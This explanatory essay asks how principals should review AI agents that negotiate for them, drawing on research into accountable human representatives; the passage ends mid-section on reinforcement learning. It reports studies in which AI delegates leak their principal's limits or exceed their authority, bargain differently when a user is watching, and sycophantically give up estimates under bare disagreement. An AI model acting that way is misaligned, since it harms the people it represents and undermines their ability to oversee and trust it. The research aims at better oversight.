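# How principals should review AI agents that negotiate for them, in light of research on accountable human negotiators

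## Negotiating through an agent, and the ways its work is reviewed

In a negotiation, two or more parties try to agree on terms that each prefers to having no deal. People often negotiate on behalf of others. Lawyers settle claims for clients, union officers bargain over their members' pay, and buyers at large firms haggle with suppliers for their employers. In the past few years some firms, and more recently some individuals, have begun to give this work to AI agents, which are programs that can write to the other side, make offers and accept them. Most of these agents now run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

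The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone negotiates. A human who negotiates for others is a representative, and an AI agent that does so is an AI delegate. The counterparty is whoever is on the other side, human or AI. Most principals don't watch every message as it goes out, so they check the work in another way, such as by reading a stored record or by approving or rejecting the final deal. However, psychologists have studied human representatives for half a century and have learned that people may bargain differently when they know someone will judge them for it.

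### What a missed deal costs

A buyer might be willing to pay up to 100 for a used bicycle that the seller would let go for 60. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would still prefer to no deal. The range between them is the bargaining zone, where any price leaves both sides better off than no deal. If the seller wanted at least 110, the zone would be empty, and no sale would be the right result.

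A sale at any price inside the zone creates a surplus of 40, the difference between what the bicycle is worth to the buyer and what it is worth to the seller. The price determines only how they split it. At 70 the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10, and at 90 the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30.

If they end the negotiation without a deal, which is called an impasse, the pair loses the whole 40. Missing a deal inside the zone benefits neither side, whereas a poor price for one side is an equal gain for the other.

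Negotiators can easily miss a deal that would benefit both sides, because neither knows the other's limit. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knowing only that the seller's limit is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100. An offer of 50 succeeds half the time and leaves the buyer 50 ahead, for an average gain of 25. An offer of 60 succeeds more often but leaves the buyer only 40 ahead, for an average gain of 24. No offer does better than 50, so a sensible buyer offers 50. If the seller's limit is 60, the seller refuses, and the two lose the 40 they could have shared. Real bargaining has more rounds, but the same trade-off remains. Tough negotiators, who make high demands, offer few and small concessions, and are ready to walk away, win a larger share of the gains when they reach a deal but risk losing more deals.

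AI agents face the same trade-off. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their co-authors ran a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries designed agents that negotiated with one another over 180,000 times. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one entrant told its agent to win by ruthless tactics and to ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself. This was only one agent, but the organisers also found that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones across the competition.

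Still, not every impasse inside a bargaining zone is a blunder. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022) reviewed the research on negotiations that end without agreement, and they object to treating all of these as failures. A party may turn down an acceptable price to look tough to the rest of the market. Two negotiators may both stop because the people they represent are not ready for a deal yet. A bad agreement can also be worse than none if one side later sabotages it or the two end up in court.

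Schweinsberg and his co-authors therefore sort impasses by whether both sides, one side or neither wanted them. They asked survey participants about their most recent negotiation that had ended without agreement. Both sides had wanted the impasse in 17% of these negotiations, one side had forced it on the other in 39%, and neither had wanted it in 44%. The shares are rough because they rely on one side's memory, and negotiators often have to guess what the other side wanted.

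A dealer who would otherwise sell a bicycle for 60 may refuse that price because the next ten customers will hear about it. This concern raises the dealer's reservation value, so the zone of possible agreement may be empty. An impasse is needless when the zone was not empty even after counting such concerns. A principal who learns only that a delegate walked away can't tell whether the impasse was needless, because the counterparty's limit usually stays hidden.

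In the same survey, 29% of respondents' most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in an impasse, though a deal may not have been available in all of them. Laboratory rates are lower, but the review gives good reasons to distrust them as a guide to real life. Many standard exercises have a much wider bargaining zone than, say, a car purchase, and some penalize impasse heavily in the payoffs. Participants also know that an experimenter or professor is hoping for a deal.

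According to the review, impasses are more likely when the parties pay agents to negotiate for them than when they negotiate directly, partly because the agents' fees reduce the bargaining zone. If the buyer and the seller of the bicycle each owed an agent 15, the buyer could pay no more than 85 and the seller would need at least 75, so a zone of 40 would shrink to 10. An AI delegate costs very little per negotiation, so this cause should matter much less. That is an inference from the price of software, and it doesn't account for how the delegate negotiates.

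Without oversight, AI agents seem to err in the other direction, toward accepting bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated supply-contract negotiations between LLM agents, deliberately leaving out the approval layers and human sign-off that businesses normally use with such systems. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, against 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. A principal therefore has to worry about both bad deals and missed good ones, and a check that prevents bad deals may do nothing about missed ones, or may cause more of them.

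### What the principal hands over

According to *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), someone who asks an AI agent to settle a refund dispute or sell a bicycle gives it private information, a stake in the outcome, and authority to bind that person.

The principal gives the delegate authority through a mandate, meaning the instructions and limits set before the negotiation. A mandate can be more than a single number. Liu's simulated principals set two thresholds, with an "ask me first" band between them. The buyer of the bicycle might let the delegate accept any price up to 80 on its own, require it to ask about prices between 80 and 100, and forbid it to go higher.

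The private information includes the reservation value itself, and an agent that handles it carelessly can lose its principal's gains from the deal. Liu tested this with a simple rule-based agent and a scripted counterparty. When the agent played carefully, it captured on average 0.70 of the surplus that a faithful negotiator could have won. Liu then added one sentence in which the agent stated its principal's reservation value, and left the rest of its strategy unchanged. Every agreement landed exactly on that value, so the captured surplus fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because Liu scripted the counterparty to exploit any such slip in full, which LLM counterparties often fail to do. But a seller who learns that the buyer can go to 100 still has little reason to accept 70.

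As for the stake, it stays the principal's. The delegate will never ride the bicycle or miss the money.

The law has long had rules for human agents. Liu draws five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American legal reference work: loyalty to the principal's interests, staying within the authority granted, keeping confidences, candour and diligence. Liu's benchmark tests 17 openly downloadable models on these duties by checking the logs of their negotiations. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst, and Liu did not test the leading commercial models, so the average is a poor guide to any given product. The finding that carries over is that an agent can breach its duties and still reach an acceptable deal. With all but one of the models, the agent disclosed its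 principal's limit more often than it agreed to a deal outside that limit.

### Where AI delegates already bargain

Purchasing departments were the first to use AI negotiators, because they had a backlog of contracts that no human had time to negotiate. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms that often went unnegotiated. Hiring more human buyers would have cost more than it brought in, so the company turned to a chatbot that negotiates by text with suppliers' staff. According to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from ASCM, a trade association for supply-chain managers, the chatbot reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and has precise limits on what it may concede.

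Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI negotiators for supplier deals at scale, MIT Sloan reported in June 2026. The companies do not all give these agents the same freedom. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) places such systems on a scale of autonomy. At the shipping company Maersk, the AI bargains over several rounds and a human expert approves the final agreement. At Walmart, the AI settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Pactum, whose agents Walmart uses, advertises in *Capture savings* that its customers set the rules, thresholds and escalation before launch.

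Some buyers give their agents much less authority at first. In a Chinese news report by 鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil describes how customers come to trust the purchasing agents that his start-up, Lio, sells to large companies. Initially, the agent only proposes a move in each round, and a person checks the proposal before it goes out. As trust grows, customers let the agent handle deals worth thousands of dollars alone, then tens of thousands and more. Keil is describing a product he sells, but his account fits PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), which describes companies still working out how much authority to give software that already closes deals.

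Consumer uses are more recent. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which negotiates for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run two trials among its own staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the first, in which 69 employees' agents made 186 deals over real belongings with no human sign-off. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes the second, in which employees in six offices each had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes and then sent an agent to trade books for them. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they were trading for.

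### Four ways to review the work

Principals who want to know what a delegate did on their behalf have four main options, which they can combine.

- Keeping a log means storing the delegate's offers, messages and actions, whether or not anyone ever opens the record.
- Reading the transcript means going through what the delegate and the counterparty actually wrote to each other.
- Approving the finished deal means letting the delegate bargain but not bind the principal until the principal agrees to the terms.
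- Judging the process means assessing how the delegate negotiated, whatever terms it came back with.

Principals can log more of an agent's work than they can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Those agents do many kinds of office work, and negotiation is at most a small part of it, but a firm with 2,000 supplier talks running at once (the figure ASCM gives for Walmart's chatbot) would have the same problem. Most logs will go unread, and an agent that adjusts its conduct to a reader may or may not do so when its work is only logged.

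Approving a deal also differs from judging the process that led to it. Suppose the buyer's delegate reveals that it can go to 100 and returns with a price of 98. The buyer approves the price because it is within the mandate, and has no way of knowing that 70 was possible. Someone judging the process would notice the disclosure immediately. They might also praise a delegate that bargained well and was right to end without a deal.

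Keeping a log, reading the transcript, approving the deal and judging the process can all catch mistakes, but they may also change how an AI delegate bargains. Negotiators are accountable when they must justify their conduct to someone who will judge it and can reward or punish them. Accountable human representatives often bargain harder and sometimes miss deals that both sides wanted. An AI delegate has no job or reputation to protect, so the pattern may not carry over. However, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that AI delegates bargained more aggressively, and earned 13.7% more on average, when a simulated user was there to consult and had to consent to the deal. Do any of the four kinds of review make an AI delegate bargain like an accountable human representative, including reaching needless impasses?

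## Why human representatives bargain harder when they must answer to someone

Whether reviewing an AI delegate makes it bargain harder depends partly on why review makes people bargain harder. The usual explanation in psychology is that representatives who expect to be judged try to guess what their judges want, usually conclude that the judges want to win, and bargain hard to gain their approval.

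### From expecting a verdict to refusing an offer

In experiments on accountability, constituents, the people a representative acts for, usually judge the representative and control some reward. In *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, Gelfand and Realo (1999) took this set-up from earlier studies and noted that outside the laboratory the reward may be pay or a promotion, but also recognition and status within the group. The constituents mostly judge the result, which makes this outcome accountability. Judging how a representative negotiated, whatever the result, may have different effects.

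Suppose a cycling club sends a member to buy the used bicycle, which is worth up to 100 to the club and which the seller would sell for as little as 60. The member must report to the club's committee, which decides who handles the club's money next time. The committee hasn't said whether getting the bicycle matters more than getting it cheaply, so the member has to guess.

In experiments, representatives tend to assume that their constituents want to win. Gruder (1971), in *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining*, found that representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. The representatives may have been right, but they act on the assumption either way. Benton and Druckman found that representatives given no instructions bargained much like those told to compete.

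Accountable people also tend to choose what will please their judges, even when another choice would do more good. Gelfand and Realo cite a 1978 experiment by Adelberg and Batson on dividing help when there wasn't enough for everyone. Accountable participants more often chose the rule they thought their constituents would like over the one that would have helped those constituents most.

Suppose the seller asks the club member for 85. Paying it would leave the club 15 better off than having no deal, but someone on the committee may ask why the price wasn't 70. Refusing is easier to explain, because the member can report that the seller wouldn't budge, and the committee can't learn that one more round would have brought the price down to 75. The club's accounts would show a high price but not a missed deal. The experiments below don't isolate this asymmetry, which is an inference from how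 negotiations work, but it would explain why accountable representatives become so reluctant to concede.

### What happens at the table

Benton's 1972 experiment compared representatives who were accountable to constituents with others who were not, in distributive bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as with a price. According to Gelfand and Realo's summary, talks between accountable representatives took longer, involved more rejected offers and fewer concessions, and ended in more unequal deals.

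The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. In *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, Druckman (1993) converted the results of many bargaining experiments to a common scale. On that scale, Benton's result is a correlation of .26 between accountability and reluctance to yield. The underlying test (F = 2.95 with 40 degrees of freedom) was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in twenty.

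Other experiments also found that accountable negotiators bargain harder. In Gruder's experiment, accountable bargainers yielded less than unaccountable ones, with correlations of .24 and .34 on two measures. Whether the opponent bargained fairly or exploitatively had a stronger correlation, .54, with how much people yielded.

Many negotiations cover more than price, and in these, toughness can hurt both sides. Suppose the bicycle's seller badly wants cash today and has no use for a spare pair of wheels, while the buyer can easily pay today and needs the wheels. If the buyer pays today and the seller includes the wheels, they reach an integrative agreement, a deal that benefits both sides because they value the issues differently. To find it, at least one of them has to reveal what they care about, which a negotiator who makes threats and refuses to make concessions is unlikely to do.

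Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer tested accountable representatives in bargaining of this kind in 1981. According to Gelfand and Realo, highly accountable representatives made more threats, committed themselves more firmly to positions, argued more and tried harder to dominate the other party. They also got lower outcomes than less accountable ones, which left the constituents whose approval they presumably wanted with a worse deal.

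A more recent experiment, *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues, 2017), measured the loss. Public administration students bargained in threes over who would join a coalition and how its members would split the points. A coalition of all three was worth 80 points, while a pair was worth 70, 60 or 40, depending on who was in it. The pairs worth 70 or 60 could do better by excluding the third player, since an even split of 60 gives each member 30 points, while an even split of 80 among three gives each less than 27.

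Some students bargained only for themselves. Others had a personal viewer, who received points equal to 30% of what the student earned. The viewer commented partway through each round and could deduct two points at the end by showing a red card.

Groups without viewers formed the full coalition in 89% of rounds, compared with 37% for groups with viewers. Over six rounds, groups without viewers collected an average of 464 out of a possible 480 points, while groups with viewers collected 375. Groups with viewers also failed to reach any deal in 4 of 60 rounds, while groups without viewers reached a deal in all 54 of theirs. The four failures could easily be due to chance, but the drop in full coalitions is much too large for that, even with only 19 groups in the experiment.

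The viewers could comment on strategy during a round, so some of the harder bargaining may have come from what they told the players rather than from what the players guessed the viewers wanted. Their verdicts don't suggest that they approved of failing to reach a deal. They showed a red card after 33% of outcomes without a deal and after 11% of full coalitions, though the 33% comes from only four rounds.

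### Deadlines that backfire

Tough negotiators may still settle, so the claim that harder bargaining leads to needless impasse needs separate evidence. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on time pressure.

Deadlines normally help people agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that high time pressure led to more concessions and made agreement more likely. The effects were weaker when the opponent was inflexible and tough.

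Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation*, suspected that representatives would react to time pressure differently from people bargaining for themselves. In their experiment, negotiators bargained either for themselves or on behalf of constituents, under high or low time pressure. The payoffs were those of the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to concede, but the worst outcome for both is an impasse, when neither does.

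Time pressure made the people who bargained for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made representatives more competitive and more likely to reach an impasse.

One plausible explanation is that representatives need time to find a concession their constituents will accept, and when time runs short, they fall back on assuming that constituents want firmness. This is an inference from the mechanism, and other explanations could fit the same pattern.

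The experiment used a game of chicken, in which both sides always prefer some agreement to a crash, so every impasse was needless. But chicken also rewards holding out against an opponent who gives in, which may tempt representatives to take more risk than they would when haggling over a bicycle. The experiment shows that accountability can cause needless impasses, but not how often this happens in ordinary bargaining.

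### How much harder

Druckman pooled more than 70 bargaining experiments from 25 years to see which features of a negotiation make people hold firm. The main outcome was yielding, which covers concessions, movement away from an opening position and willingness to compromise. The effects are correlations, where 0 means a feature makes no difference and 1 means it explains everything.

Negotiators who represented a group were more reluctant to yield than those who bargained for themselves, with an average correlation of .24. That accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people yield. In a room split evenly between representatives and people bargaining for themselves, about 38% of the representatives would be in the more yielding half, compared with 62% of the others. Representatives also took longer to reach a resolution, with a correlation of .26.

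Accountability does make negotiators bargain harder, but other factors matter more. How negotiators prepared had a correlation of .39 with yielding, and those who had planned a strategy gave less ground than those who had studied the issues. Whether they approached the talks cooperatively or competitively also had a correlation of .39. The correlation for being watched by teammates or other onlookers was .28.

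The average of .24 includes one experiment, by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt in 1984, that went strongly the other way, with a correlation of −.46. Without it, the average rises to .30. Druckman attributes the experiment's negative result to the representatives having a cooperative outlook and giving ground to settle.

The true average correlation may, however, be lower than the published one. Two of the largest experiments on representation found correlations of only .16 and .05, while the three smallest found between .39 and .53. We would expect this pattern if small studies were published mainly when they found something striking.

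The 1993 figures come from a working paper that does not estimate the effect of accountability separately. It groups people who must answer to constituents with people who merely act on a group's behalf. The published version, Druckman's *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1994), makes accountability a separate, ninth variable. Accountability and representation both had significantly weaker effects than orientation, preparation, time pressure and the initial distance between the parties' positions. Visibility was among the weakest influences. Strong pressure on representatives to account to their constituents did not make the effects any larger.

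Druckman disagreed with the psychologists Blake and Mouton, who held that group membership and loyalty made representatives so competitive. Druckman thought their experiments did not separate the effect of representation from other factors, such as how the representatives had prepared and whether the problem allowed any compromise. *Justice Turning Points and Bridging Research and Practice*, Druckman's later look back over this work, traces the same conclusion to a 1968 experiment in which the situation and the negotiator's attitudes mattered more than the role of representative.

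The effect is weak on average but can be strong in some settings. Comparing the experiments with the largest and smallest effects, Druckman found that representatives held out more when their teammates were in the room, when they answered to a superior, when there was no obvious compromise, and when they began the negotiation with a competitive mindset. Druckman offers these as hypotheses for new experiments, since the comparison rests on a few studies that differed in several ways.

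Druckman studied how such conditions combine by giving scientists and diplomats scenarios in a simulated international conference on industrial emissions. The scenarios included several features meant to encourage compromise or several meant to prevent it. The combined features had a correlation of .59 with yielding, compared with an average of .31 across experiments that varied one feature at a time. Even so, participants did not rate being their delegation's primary representative as an important reason for their decisions. They gave more weight to media coverage in the later stages.

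For someone deciding how to review a delegate, the biggest gap in this meta-analysis is that it reports yielding and time to resolution but not the rate of impasse. The evidence that accountable representatives concede less is broader than the evidence that they miss deals.

### When the audience prefers cooperation

If representatives bargain harder because they think their constituents want toughness, then those who think their constituents want something else should bargain differently. Gelfand and Realo tested this. Almost all the earlier experiments had used American participants, for whom competing might be the approved way to bargain. Gelfand and Realo reasoned that accountability makes people follow whatever norm they have learned, and that people who define themselves through their relationships and groups, a trait they call collectivism, have learned to value harmony.

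In their first study, 102 Caucasian and Asian American students at an American university bargained in pairs over the terms of an advertisement. Each student was told to act for a partner, the "manager". On two of the four issues, the discount and the number of colours, one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, the payment date and the circulation, mattered more to one side than the other, so both could gain if each gave way on the issue that mattered less to them. If a pair traded fully, each student would earn 6,200 points.

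Accountable representatives knew before the talks that they would have to justify the deal in a one-page essay. The manager would read it, evaluate them and decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. The other representatives knew that their agreement would stay confidential and that the tickets would be split evenly.

Gelfand and Realo measured collectivism with 16 attitude questions. Among accountable pairs, those that were more collectivist were more willing to concede, reported behaving more cooperatively, and earned more points. Among unaccountable pairs, all three relationships were reversed. Gelfand and Realo suggest that people without an audience feel released from what their culture expects of them, so collectivists compete more and individualists cooperate more.

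In their second study, 109 American and Estonian students read about a similar negotiation and predicted how it would go. Collectivist students expected a more cooperative negotiation if they would have to justify the result to a manager who set their pay. Here too, the pattern reversed when nobody would evaluate them.

Earlier researchers advised representatives to escape their constituents' scrutiny where they could. Gelfand and Realo think this advice is good for individualists but bad for collectivists, who may do better under scrutiny.

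The studies support the general idea better than any prediction about a particular person or culture. The first had only 51 pairs, and the effects narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Estonian students were no more collectivist than the Americans, so the second study is better evidence about differences between individuals than between countries. Every pair in the first study shared an ethnic background and a gender, and the researchers expect that collectivists might compete just as hard against outsiders.

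They also measured the representatives' own values but did not ask what the representatives thought their managers wanted. The idea that representatives act on a guess about their managers' wishes is therefore still partly an inference. It fits Gruder's finding and the cooperative representatives in Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's study who gave ground to settle.

### The conditions for toughening

On this evidence, review makes a negotiator tougher only under certain conditions. Three of these conditions explain most of the effect, and an AI delegate may fail to meet any of them.

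- The negotiator knows about the review while the bargaining is still going on. Gelfand and Realo told their accountable representatives about the essay and the evaluation before the talks began. A review that comes as a surprise can't change offers that have already gone out. Even punishment seems to matter less than the prospect of judgment: in the coalition experiment, a red card in one round had no measurable effect on a player's score in the next.

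- The negotiator has a stake in the verdict. The stake can be small, since lottery tickets and a two-point deduction were enough in the laboratory, and Druckman's finding that strong pressure adds nothing suggests that raising it may not matter much. Diluting it does seem to matter. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that negotiators working alone became competitive when they were accountable to constituents, but that in teams the pressure was spread out and each member felt little responsibility for the outcome.

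- The negotiator believes that the audience wants toughness. Without instructions, people in the mostly American experiments usually assumed so. An audience can also make its wishes known, though not always evenly: *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a later review, reports that hawkish constituents sway representatives more than dovish ones do. A negotiator who believes the audience would rather have a fair deal than a hard-won one may respond to the same review by conceding more.

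## Whether AI delegates respond to accountability as people do

An AI delegate learns of a review only through the text it receives. Its negotiating habits come from two conflicting sources: human writing, in which negotiators often haggle hard, and training that rewarded agreeable answers.

### Whether the delegate has any sign of a review

A language model responds to its input, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and anything its tools return. If a firm archives every message its delegate sends but the prompt never mentions the archive, the archive doesn't change the input and so can't change an offer. Nor can a principal's later decision to read the transcript. But the cycling-club member who has reported to the committee before will expect to report again, even if no one mentions it.

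A delegate may still infer that someone will review its work. If its mandate says to consult the principal about prices between 80 and 100, it can infer that the principal will see some of the offers. A tool for submitting deals for approval implies the same. Some agents also carry notes from one task to the next, and those notes may record how the principal judged the last deal. Principals therefore control much of the evidence for this inference, perhaps without noticing that an instruction about approval also signals that someone will judge the delegate.

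### Approval without a career

An AI delegate earns no bonus for buying a bicycle cheaply and gains nothing from approval, but its training could still make it behave like someone seeking approval. Developers train chat models partly by having people compare answers and then adjusting the model towards the kind they prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) cites several studies in which models trained this way gave up their own answer when a user disputed it, a habit known as sycophancy.

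Wang tested whether models adjust their judgments to suit the people around them in auditing, where researchers had already studied human professionals. Each model played a senior associate on an audit team and had to estimate a balance, such as the amount that a manufacturer's customers owed but would never pay. In one case, the company's management had set aside $850,000, while the audit team's own calculation came to about $1.95 million.

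The model first gave its own estimate. When it had only management's explanation, it stayed at or near the audit team's figure. When management also supplied three supporting documents, the estimate moved towards management's figure, significantly so in eleven of the twelve settings Wang tested. Each setting was one model at one level of reasoning, and the models came from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families.

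The model then received a single message from someone who had read the assessment, thought the estimate too high (or too low), and asked for a reconsideration without offering new information. This challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer. For comparison, a neutral message only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate, to measure how much the estimate would change without a challenge.

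The partner's bare disagreement moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve settings. The fellow associate and the outside reviewer each did so in seven, though the associate's seven fall to three after correcting for the number of settings tested. The finance chief had much less effect. When that challenger pushed towards the company's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet never lowered their estimates. Claude Haiku did so in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter.

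The models' responses seem to have depended on whether the challenger had an interest in the answer. A stranger from another firm influenced them about as much as a colleague did, so belonging to the same organisation made little difference.

The models varied widely in how far they yielded. Compared with the neutral message, the partner's challenge shifted GPT-6 Astra's estimate by about 1% of the distance between management's figure and the audit team's, which is indistinguishable from zero. The shift was 24% for Claude Sonnet and 67% for Gemma with reasoning switched on. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus shifted almost only when the challenger called the estimate too low, which is the cautious direction in auditing. Most of the other models shifted in both directions.

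Wang also tested hints of a career reward. In some trials the partner added that the promotion round was near and that the associate was the front runner. In others the finance chief mentioned that the company would be hiring and admired the associate's work. The models revised less after these hints than when the challenger added an irrelevant remark, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday, whereas ambitious juniors would be expected to revise more. On average, the revisions shrank by 5.8% of the distance between the two figures. The models also became far more likely to refer the matter to someone senior and to describe the hint as a threat to their independence.

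Flattery may explain part of this effect. Both hints praised the associate, and an early version of the irrelevant remark, in which the partner approved of the working papers, also made the models stand firmer. Compared with that version, the career hint produced a significant further reduction in only four settings. Nearly all the commercial models called the client's job hint a threat, but Claude Opus never described the partner's promotion hint as one.

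The promotion hint is the closer parallel for a principal, since rewarding a good deal isn't bribery. But Wang's hints always came with a request to change an answer without a reason, which invites suspicion. A principal's promise to keep using a delegate that gets good prices includes no such request, so a model might respond to it quite differently.

The larger limit is that Wang studied estimates, not bargaining. The models had no counterparty, made no offers and could not lose a deal. They also reacted to a verdict they had already received, whereas the human representatives in the laboratory became tougher before any verdict arrived. Wang also did not give human participants the same task, so the contrast with human auditors comes from comparing separate experiments.

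It seems reasonable to infer that a principal who remarks halfway through a negotiation that the price is too high, without saying why, may well change the agent's next offer. The size of the change would depend heavily on the model.

Wang borrows a distinction from social psychology between yielding to keep someone's approval and yielding because one treats their opinion as information. Wang reasons that an LLM agent has nothing to gain or lose, so if it yields, it must be treating the opinion as information. That is an assumption, and a model trained on human approval may have learned to defer without judging who is right. In negotiation, a delegate that treats a principal's complaint as information about what the principal wants will respond to a better explanation, while one that defers may follow whatever the last message seemed to favour.

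### A start from the other end

The evidence mostly suggests that AI delegates treat reaching a deal as their goal. People who negotiate for others without instructions tend instead to assume that their constituents want to win, and a model trained on human writing could easily have learned the same assumption.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that even leading models routinely abandoned a contested position after limited resistance. They attribute this to openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus, qualities that make a good assistant. Their detailed counts come from a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial products. As a buyer on a simulated marketplace, the small model opened on average at 96% of the most its principal would pay, and 62% of its opening messages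 revealed that limit or the budget. In another game, for an item listed at $275, it opened at its principal's target of $209 and eventually paid the full $275.

The 98.9% agreement rate that Liang and Xu report needs careful interpretation, even though it seems to fit the same pattern. It comes from 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. A model that left without a deal got nothing, and the prompts disclosed almost everything except the buyer's demand, so a profitable deal was always available and fairly easy to find.

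How the agents split the gains is better evidence of softness. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each of them was, expressed as the share of a deal's value that would remain after each extra round of talks. In theory, the more patient side should take most of the surplus, because it loses less by waiting. When the buyer was much more patient, the predicted buyer's share was about 91%, but buyers got 71%. When the seller was much more patient, the predicted buyer's share was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. All nine models tended towards an even split, even when they had the stronger position.

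This softness isn't universal, and it may be fading. In Hua and colleagues' marketplace, where a score of 1 means the buyer captured the whole surplus, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.73 and the later GPT-5.5 averaged 0.99. Soft agents also don't always reach deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an untrained model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer. The model made offers above its own budget in 10% of negotiations, yet it reached a deal in only 73% of those where one was possible.

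The human findings can't be applied directly to AI delegates. Accountability made human representatives firmer, though they were often quite firm already. The same pressure might help a principal whose AI delegate pays $275 for an item the principal hoped to get for $209.

### Warmth, dominance and lost deals

The MIT competition has the most data on whether firmness loses deals between AI agents. Its 253 entrants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) analysed about 120,000 of these negotiations. They had a language model score every prompt for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's position) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

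Warm agents reached deals more often, both over a single price and over several issues. In completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more, though dominant agents also left less total value for the two sides to share. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

That last finding seems to clash with Walsh's account of the published paper, which covers over 180,000 negotiations. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. Both findings could hold if coldness loses deals and assertiveness by itself mostly doesn't. An agent that holds out for a price while thanking the counterparty for its patience scores high on both warmth and assertiveness. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor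 alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves.

The entrants chose their own prompts, so warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent with the best overall results had one of the highest deal rates, yet it reached agreement in only 81% of its negotiations. Agents with human-written strategies missed many more deals than Liang and Xu's agents did under a uniform prompt, although the two sets of negotiations differed in many other ways.

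Separating warmth from dominance is useful for review. Accountable human representatives became threatening and domineering as well as reluctant to concede, but a delegate that became firmer about price and stayed courteous might lose few deals. Hua and colleagues got roughly this combination when they trained their small model on results. In a game about dividing camping supplies, the share of its messages containing firm commitments rose from 1% to 11%, and the share that were polite rose from 16% to 59%.

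### Toughening through the prompt

Review could make an AI delegate bargain harder through the wording of its prompt, through training or memory that favours approved deals, or through a principal who reacts to what the review finds. Only the prompt route has direct evidence. Pan and colleagues found that agents bargained more aggressively when a simulated user had a say.

Other experiments confirm that prompts can change bargaining, though their prompts didn't mention review. In Liang and Xu's core experiment, all the experimental conditions together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The patience figures accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

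More patience in the prompt didn't always help. Liang and Xu compared prompts that stated the principal's real patience with prompts that understated it. When delay cost the principal little, every seller model did best on average with the true figure, but five of the nine buyer models earned more with the understated one. The counterparty could see these figures, which rarely happens outside an experiment, so the result may not hold in a market. Still, it suggests that a principal can't assume a sterner instruction produces a better bargain. In Anthropic's Project Deal, instructions to negotiate aggressively made no measurable difference.

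A sentence such as "your principal will review this deal" could therefore make one model bargain harder, have no effect on another, and make a third more cautious about overpaying but no less friendly. A firm can't predict the effect from the wording, but it can measure it by running the same simulated negotiations with and without the sentence.

### Toughening through training and memory

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model on the results of its negotiations. The model negotiates many times, and each round of training makes the conduct that scored well more likely. This resembles outcome accountability, except that the judgment affects the model's later behaviour and does so even if the model doesn't expect to be judged.

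Liu and colleagues trained a buyer this way against another language model playing the seller, and scored the buyer on the share of the surplus it captured. For the bicycle worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, a price of 70 would score 0.75. No deal scored 0, and an offer above the budget scored −1.

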